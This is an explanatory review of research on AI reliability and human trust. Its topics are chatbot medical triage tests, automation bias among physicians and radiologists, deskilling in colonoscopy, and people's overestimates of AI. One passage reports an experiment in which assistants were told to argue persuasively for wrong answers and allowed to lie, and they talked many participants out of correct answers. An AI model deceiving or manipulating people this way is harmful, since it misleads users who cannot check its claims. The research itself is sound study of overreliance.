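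The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 gave 217 wrong answers out of 450, and 216 of them recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. Sending people to a doctor unnecessarily wastes time and money, but it is much safer than recommending too little care. The study provides little evidence about missed emergencies, since only two of its 45 cases were emergencies.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases, each presented in one message that contained all the necessary facts. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of the emergencies, meaning that they advised less urgent care than the patient needed. Because the cases overlap, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%. Most errors (97%) were again on the cautious side. The chatbots' stated confidence did not help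 identify the dangerous errors, because they reported high confidence in all 23.

### ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported a much worse figure for emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they reported that ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, under-triaged 52% of them. They tested it within days of its launch on 7 January 2026, and the figure made headlines in February.

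The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results and other measurements, which made 60 cases. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. This gave 16 variants of each case and 960 responses. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was. ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the range, with 93% accuracy on cases that could wait for weeks. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it sent 65% to a doctor and none to an emergency department.

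The 52% figure represents 33 of 64 responses, all from just two scenarios. According to the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a later test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it missed none in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would give 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the product fails people in an emergency, because the scenarios were not chosen to match the emergencies that users bring to it.

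In the peer review file for the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, a reviewer made the related objection that changing the patient's race or sex hardly altered the answers, so the researchers had effectively tested the system fewer than 960 times.

The asthma failure is still worrying. ChatGPT Health identified that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

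The crisis safeguard was unreliable too. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to show a banner with a crisis line to users at risk of suicide. In one scenario the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case, it appeared in none. The supplementary figures fit an erratic pattern better than the inverted one Ramaswamy and colleagues describe, in which the banner appears more reliably for patients at lower risk. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind and in 23 of 96 responses to those who did not, but all 23 came from a single scenario.

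OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design was "a misleading reflection of [the chatbot's] performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also said it had built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access so far. But *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, reports 40 million daily users for the tool. That figure probably covers health questions to ChatGPT as a whole.

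Before publication, reviewers had similarly complained to Ramaswamy and colleagues that real patients don't write like the test cases or ask for a single letter as an answer. The researchers replied that a fixed format makes scoring reproducible, and that tidy, complete cases are easier than real ones, so the true error rate is probably no lower. Bean and colleagues' finding that people leave out symptoms supports the second point. But Ramaswamy and colleagues hadn't tried any other format, so they couldn't know whether asking for a letter had caused errors.

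One reviewer also doubted that many people would consult a chatbot in an emergency instead of calling an ambulance, though some surely will. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten US health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside 8am to 5pm. Many people therefore ask when their doctor's office is closed, although the share is roughly what one would expect if people asked evenly around the clock.

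### How the answer format changed the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera tested the effect of this format (*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, 2026) by giving each of five leading models an asthma case 25 times with a forced choice and 25 times with a free answer. With the forced choice, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 16% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

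This is good evidence that a test format can make a capable model look dangerous, but weak evidence about ChatGPT Health. The product wasn't available in the researchers' region, so they tested general models. Ramaswamy and colleagues' log lists a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, as the product's model. LLMs also wrote the scenarios in the March experiment, under a doctor's direction, and judged the free-text answers in its wider comparison of formats.

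The original prompts also gave mixed results. GPT-5.2, which had often picked the wrong letter on the rewritten asthma case, picked the right one in all 16 variants of the original case without measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only seven of those 16, although it had made no mistakes on the rewritten case.

A later version of the paper reversed part of the March result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the four original emergency cases, varying the wording and the answer format separately. The table shows the share of answers that were less urgent than "go to the emergency department now".

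| Wording of the case | Answer as one letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | 21% | 50% |

Here the free answers looked worse, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural interaction corrects poor triage. Each percentage comes from only 24 to 48 answers, so the exact values matter less than the direction. The 17% is not far from ChatGPT Health's record of one miss in four on the same four prompts.

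Free-text answers scored as misses often gave sensible advice. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The LLM judges had to assign this answer a single letter, and chose the one for "within 24–48 hours". A doctor reviewed 23 sampled answers, mostly difficult ones, and rated 20 as safe. The sample is too small to show that the advice is safe in general, but it suggests that the 50% figure overstates the danger.

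### Hidden assumptions in health benchmarks

A score on written cases can predict what happens to patients only if several unstated assumptions hold. One is that the case includes what a patient would know. To make the version of the ketoacidosis case without measurements, Ramaswamy and colleagues deleted the test results but kept the same correct answer. But the patient had type 1 diabetes and would normally have a glucose reading available, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out, so the edited case is unlikely to match a real patient.

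Most benchmarks also assume that there is one right answer. The doctor who checked Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately, and that case accounts for 28 of the 33 misses behind the 52%. Agreement is even harder to reach on psychiatric cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate the urgency of their psychiatric cases, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Even a very good chatbot can't match an individual clinician's ratings much more often than that.

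Nearly all of these tests rest on the assumption that one message is enough. In the later experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, about 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model hadn't yet been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. A real patient could have replied, which might have changed the advice. It is uncertain whether the advice would have improved, because Bean and colleagues' participants could reply as often as they liked and still did no better than people with a search engine.

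A test's design can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. Complete cases and exam questions made the 2024 models look far more useful to patients than they were. When three newer models had to answer by choosing a letter, they appeared unable to recognise an asthma emergency that they recognised every time in their own words. On other cases, the same format made models look safer than their free answers did. A hospital or regulator that sees only the final percentage can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

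## Why do people believe AI is more reliable than it is?

People overestimate AI partly because they seldom find out when it was wrong. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice and recovers can't tell whether the advice helped, and a manager who relies on an AI summary may never read the original. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving people assistants that were always right, right half the time or always wrong.

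### Assistants that were always wrong

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text with an AI assistant and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

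The first two experiments used 123 and 128 psychology students at a US university. Only the first group learned the correct answer after each conversation. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get this feedback or not. The fourth recruited 386 US adults online and compared AI advisers with human ones. The table shows how often the AI persuaded people in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
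|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One they were sure of, and right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One they were sure of, and right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | One they were sure of, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people learned which assistants deserved trust. Without it, an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. (The gap between 48% and 38% is small enough to be chance.)

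In the third experiment, participants answered the fifth question correctly and were on average 95% sure of their answer, but the assistant argued for the wrong one. Participants were easier to mislead when the assistant had a good track record, and 67% of those who had learned that it was reliable let it talk them out of their correct answer.

Trust in the AI also started high. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. A perfect record raised the AI's rate only to 90%, which isn't a clear increase, but a mixed record lowered it to 55%. Feedback mostly worked by reducing the trust people already had.

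Starting with high trust was reasonable, because the participants were right only about half the time on their own and the models could answer the questions correctly when nobody told them to argue for a falsehood. The worrying result is that people without feedback never lowered their trust, though the design made that unusually hard to do. Each participant had got two of the first four questions right and two wrong, and every assistant agreed with two of their answers and disagreed with two, so participants couldn't tell which kind of assistant they had by counting disagreements. On a subject people know well, a bad assistant would contradict them more often than a good one, and they might notice. The results probably apply best to questions that people can't judge for themselves, which are often the ones they take to a chatbot.

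The task was artificial in other ways. The assistants were told to be as persuasive as possible and were allowed to lie, whereas most errors by ordinary chatbots are accidental. Participants earned nothing for correct answers. Five short chats in one sitting are also a poor substitute for months of use, although people may not learn much more from months of use without feedback.

### Long explanations

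In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint stating the answer. The hint persuaded 17% of them, while conversations with the assistant persuaded 42% of participants, so much of the persuasion must have come from the assistant's arguments.

Even the length of an explanation affects how much people trust an AI's answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people rated how likely answers from three LLMs were to be correct. In one experiment, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their ratings was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5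 is chance.

The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors that the models' explanations left out.

Steyvers and colleagues also report that people overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only about half of them right. A participant who expected a model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The finding about length doesn't have this problem, since they balanced the lengths across the same questions.

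Someone who can explain an answer at length has usually thought about it, and people likely assume the same of AI. But an LLM can produce a hundred fluent words about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one.

Tone can have a similar effect. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. People agreed with its wrong answers more often when its style was warm than when it was neutral, even though they were free to look things up.

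### Success on hard tasks

People also expect an AI that can do difficult tasks to be able to do easy ones. This is a reasonable expectation of a person, since almost anyone who can do calculus can add. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested the assumption with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for people, but its chance of success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem.

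The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance accurately. The participants expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder. Seeing it solve a hard problem raised their expectations more than seeing it solve an easy one, and seeing it fail an easy problem lowered them more than seeing it fail a hard one. All these inferences would have been reasonable about a human student.

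In a second experiment, participants chose between a person and an AI for two types of problem. People solved 78% of the easy type and 23% of the hard type, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants made 60 choices and saw whether each one succeeded. Afterwards, 34% still gave both types to the AI when it had a name and a conversational manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented the same AI as an anonymous "black box".

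People can learn from feedback how good an AI is overall and still be wrong about where it fails, partly because they only see the results of the choices they make. A participant who gives every easy problem to the AI never learns that a person would have done better. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't.

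*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows why a better model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. The second model can do more, but a user who sees it solve an advanced problem may trust it with basic calculus too and get wrong answers. The first model's user sticks to arithmetic and avoids those errors.

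Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements to study how people generalise from an LLM's answers. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, the estimates did not change. But people did generalise between some questions, sometimes wrongly. For example, seeing a correct answer to an economics calculation made them more confident that the LLM would get a simple sum right. Llama 2 got the calculation right but the sum wrong.

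The researchers used these judgements to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched best for users willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst for cautious users who wanted to be 99% sure. The second result is suggestive at most, because the scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best-matched model. They also came from a small language model trained to imitate the participants, not from people who had used GPT-4.

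### Judging the benefit to one's own work

People can't easily judge how much AI helps with a task because they don't do the same task both with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the 16 programmers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Outside experts also expected a large saving. AI slowed the programmers down, but afterward they still believed it had helped almost as much as they had expected.

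Those tools are now outdated. For its later experiment, METR also recruited 47 new programmers, who took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more. The true saving was probably larger, because the keenest users of AI were the least willing to take part.

People's own estimates have grown much faster than these measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents may have answered both questions honestly. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster, but might never have built it without AI. A manager who reads "three times as fast" as "three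 times as productive" will expect too much.

Even so, some of the answers were probably too high. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been better judges, or they may have given the earlier result too much weight. METR doesn't rule out that the typical answers are right. The respondents were also far from a random sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

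People can benefit from AI and still overestimate how well they did with it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered logic questions from a law school admission test. With an LLM they scored about three points higher, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Koch suggests that people judge their ability by the quality of what they produce, even when much of that quality comes from the AI.

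### General doubts and particular decisions

Public opinion about AI is less enthusiastic than these experiments might suggest. A 2026 commentary by Estiri for the National Academy of Medicine cites research in which only 19% of patients expected AI to make healthcare more affordable and 20% expected it to improve their relationship with their doctor. But these questions were about AI's effects on healthcare, and someone who doubts that AI will lower costs can still believe that a chatbot's diagnoses are nearly always right.

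Beliefs about what kind of thing AI is may matter more for how much people rely on it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites nationally representative studies in which the public has come to see AI as more human-like, and in which the metaphors people choose for AI are related to how much they trust it. If Dreyfuss and Raux are right, seeing AI as more human-like should make people worse at predicting where it fails, because they more readily apply their expectations of humans to it.

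Surveys of trust are a poor guide to behaviour. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them adopted its answer to the last question. About 40% would have done so by chance, given how unsure they were. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, participants noticed that the always-right assistant made fewer mistakes than the other two but followed all three equally often.

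Someone can believe that AI is often wrong and still trust a particular answer without much inconsistency. They have to decide whether to accept that answer, which comes with a plausible argument, and they may have no better source. They can't tell from general scepticism which answers to reject.

### When people trust AI too little

The habits that lead people to trust AI too much can also lead them to reject it. In a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 905 current or expecting parents saw real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were odder than others. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install it or, more oddly, on brands of baby food.

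Of the parents who saw the chatbot Dewey make the odder mistakes, 39% chose a link to it over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. In the first group 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3% in the second. Yet parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as very useful. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would probably be confused about much else, but the same mistake from a chatbot is weak evidence about its other answers.

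Rejecting AI can lead to worse results than overusing it. In the experiment with the two types of mathematics problem, the best policy would yield about 14.4 correct answers on ten problems of each type. Giving every problem to the AI would yield 13.2, and giving every problem to people would yield 10.1. Compared with the best policy, refusing the AI altogether would lose more than three times as many correct answers as using it for everything. The balance would be different if the AI's errors did more harm than people's.

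People who overestimate their own competence may also ignore good AI advice, as they tended to do in a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which Koch describes. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, some participants looked up every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never checked. Participants' existing opinions of chatbots were a better predictor of whether they checked than anything about the answer. Such habits waste effort on correct answers and let wrong ones through.

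### How institutions come to overestimate AI

Many hospitals and companies depend on the seller for evidence that an AI system works, even though they can afford, more easily than an individual can, to test it before buying. Estiri argues in a commentary that a hospital that can't check a vendor's claims on its own patients can't correct course when the claims prove false, and that few institutions have decided how bad a system's performance must get before they reassess it. This is an expert's opinion, not a survey of hospitals. Estiri also cites an IBM survey in which chief executives said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. Projects can disappoint for reasons other than inaccurate AI, but a miss rate that high suggests that many expectations were inflated.

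Accurate vendor figures can still mislead. For example, a buyer who saw only the AUROC for Epic's first sepsis model had no reason to ask how the company had defined sepsis.

Demonstrations are even weaker evidence. A system that fails on 10% of tasks has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten random tasks without an error. A buyer would have to watch about 30 tasks before a flawless run by such a system became unlikely, at around 4%. Sellers also rarely pick tasks at random. They usually show the most impressive things a system can do, and people generalise most from those successes.

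Benchmarks avoid this problem by fixing the questions in advance, but the questions can leak into a model's training data, and the model may then memorise some of the answers. Lin notes that LLMs reproduce some of their training text word for word, although they don't only copy. For example, a model that would get 60% of new questions right, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test, will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. The extra eight points won't carry over to a customer's new questions. METR points out that even without leaks, benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to score, which may cover only a narrow part of the work a buyer has in mind.

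Selective publication can lead people to overestimate an AI system even when every published result is accurate. If only the best of the four AUROCs for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had been published, readers would have expected 0.92 at their own hospitals, but Michigan's hospital got 0.82. Vendors have an obvious reason to publicise their best sites, and few hospitals would gain from publicising a failed purchase.

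Finally, an institution can draw the wrong conclusion from its own good results. Dreyfuss and Raux model a firm that can use AI for either or both of two tasks and assumes, as their participants did, that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. When AI outperforms its staff on one task, the firm concludes that the AI is more able in general and expects it to outperform them on the other. In the model, the firm never settles on using AI for only one task, even when that would be most profitable. It adopts AI too late, because early failures on easy tasks discourage it, and then adopts it too widely.

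## What happens when professionals receive wrong AI advice?

Professionals make more mistakes when an AI gives them wrong advice, even if they have been trained to use it. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, and *NEJM AI* later published the trial as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

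The physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered ones. These averages include the three cases in which neither group's advice contained a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered accuracy by about 23 points on each case they affected. The effect was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, since only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The training wasn't enough to prevent the drop in accuracy, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken the course.

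Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning, so the trial does not isolate a bias specific to machine advice. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), supports their objection, because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT. Giving a third group the same wrong advice from a human colleague would show whether the source matters. If those physicians did just as badly, the problem would be deference to advice in general.

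In the closest existing experiment, a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, physicians saw the same incorrect advice labelled as the work of either an AI or a human expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI did persuade people more often than human advisers at first, but those participants were members of the public answering questions outside their expertise.

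The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so we can't tell how much of the gap is harm from the wrong recommendations and how much is help from the right ones. A hospital deciding whether to adopt such a tool needs a comparison with no advice more than the one with a human colleague, because a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whoever suggested it.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

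Radiologists are also susceptible to wrong AI advice. In a 2023 experiment, which Sánchez also reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI product that the radiologists believed was real and new. It suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

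| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures again compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but experience seems able to protect people from being misled by some false alarms.

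Experience protected professionals less when the AI missed something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, as they examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They also looked at these cases less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But they handled false alarms well, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports.

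A likely reason is that a reader can check a marked spot at a glance, but checking an unmarked mammogram means searching the whole image, which the AI appears to have done already. A hospital that only tracked how often its staff overrode AI alerts would not detect this failure, because a cancer that the AI misses produces no alert.

Showing professionals why the AI reached its conclusion may help somewhat. Human-AI Coevolution, a website that summarises research, describes a simulation in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. In cases designed to include discordant AI advice, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of readings, but this fell to about 17% when the AI highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased AI advice.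 The two results are compatible, since some automation bias also remained in the simulation.

### Detection without AI

A doctor who catches an AI's mistakes today might catch fewer after months of relying on it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a decline at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to spot polyps. The clinics used the AI only on some days. In colonoscopies done without it, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

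The drop may have other causes, because this was an observational study and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but this doesn't account for unrecorded differences.

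The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had it, even though a randomised trial had shown that the same device increased detection by about a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance has already declined. The later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the six-point drop has nothing to do with skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after.

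*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in the three phases. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment the last was no different from the first. The AI therefore helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, but did not clearly improve or damage their skills.

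Both studies could be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided performance while the doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues measured it after AI use had ended. A temporary loss of vigilance would show up only in the first study. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have depended on it much. If the Polish result reflects a real loss of vigilance, hospitals can't assume that a reviewer who catches most errors at the start will keep doing so.

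### When doctors reject correct advice

Doctors can also do worse than the AI advising them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians worked through difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

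The trial didn't measure why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have rejected correct advice, written poor prompts, or stuck to their first impressions. Physicians using AI did better in later trials. *AI Consilium* describes one on patient management, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

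Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of rejected advice in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer and cited sources of an AI assistant called CORA, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of that gain may have come from reconsidering the question.

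In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician ended up with the right answer in 110 of these but not in the other 61 (36%). In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 (35%). The two error rates were nearly equal, but good advice was much more common than bad, so under-reliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers as overreliance.

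Based on the published counts, CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher by copying every answer. That figure probably overstates CORA's accuracy, because Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, which was fewer than half of those available. It might have been wrong more often on the rest.

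### Which error to correct

Whether doctors need to be more sceptical of AI depends on how often it is right when they disagree with it. When CORA disagreed with Chanda and colleagues' physicians, it was right in 171 cases and wrong in 48. If a general warning had made the physicians reject an extra ten percentage points of both the right and the wrong corrections, the warning would have prevented about five errors and caused about 17. It would have been worthwhile only if the errors it prevented were more than three and a half times as harmful as the errors it caused. If CORA had been wrong in 171 cases and right in 48, the same warning would have prevented about 17 errors and caused about five.

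Experiments with planted errors can make scepticism look more valuable than it would be in a clinic, where AI may be wrong less often. Qazi and colleagues made half of the treatment group's advice wrong, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120 readings, pathologists adopted the AI's error and their diagnosis got worse. If each wrong recommendation lowered a score by 23 points, as it may have done in Pakistan, an error rate of 2.3% would lower the average score by about half a point. The actual drop could be larger, because people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

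None of these experiments shows how often wrong AI advice misleads doctors in ordinary practice. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. These claims show that lawyers have begun to raise the issue, but they are little evidence of how common the harm is. AI can mislead some users and still do more good than harm overall. In a large Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms.

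Where both errors are common, a remedy has to help people tell good advice from bad, which they find hard to do unaided. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students improved and those of 26 got worse. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so how influenced a student felt did not show whether the influence had helped.

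Citations let a doctor check the evidence behind AI advice, but they may also make wrong advice more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who judged that a source supported CORA's correct answer adopted it 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no support. A source could be about the right disease without settling the question. The case counts are small, and the cause may partly run the other way, because a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

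### Whether inflated belief is the cause

People can follow wrong advice without having overestimated the system that gave it. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 scored far higher than the physicians. A physician who knew this and usually deferred to GPT-4 would get more cases right but would also adopt its occasional mistakes. The planted errors in Qazi and colleagues' trial made ChatGPT less reliable than it normally was, so a physician with an accurate view of the real product could have trusted the altered version too much.

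To test whether inflated belief causes overreliance, researchers would have to change what doctors believe about an AI while keeping its advice the same. The experiments described so far mostly changed the advice. Dratsch and colleagues probably raised their radiologists' trust by starting with ten correct suggestions, but every radiologist saw them, so the study had no lower-trust group for comparison. Dratsch suggested to Medical Xpress (2023) that showing users the probability of each AI output, or making them feel accountable for their decisions, could reduce automation bias. Only showing the probability would correct a mistaken belief about the AI.

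A follow-up trial by the group behind the Pakistani study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, came closer. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

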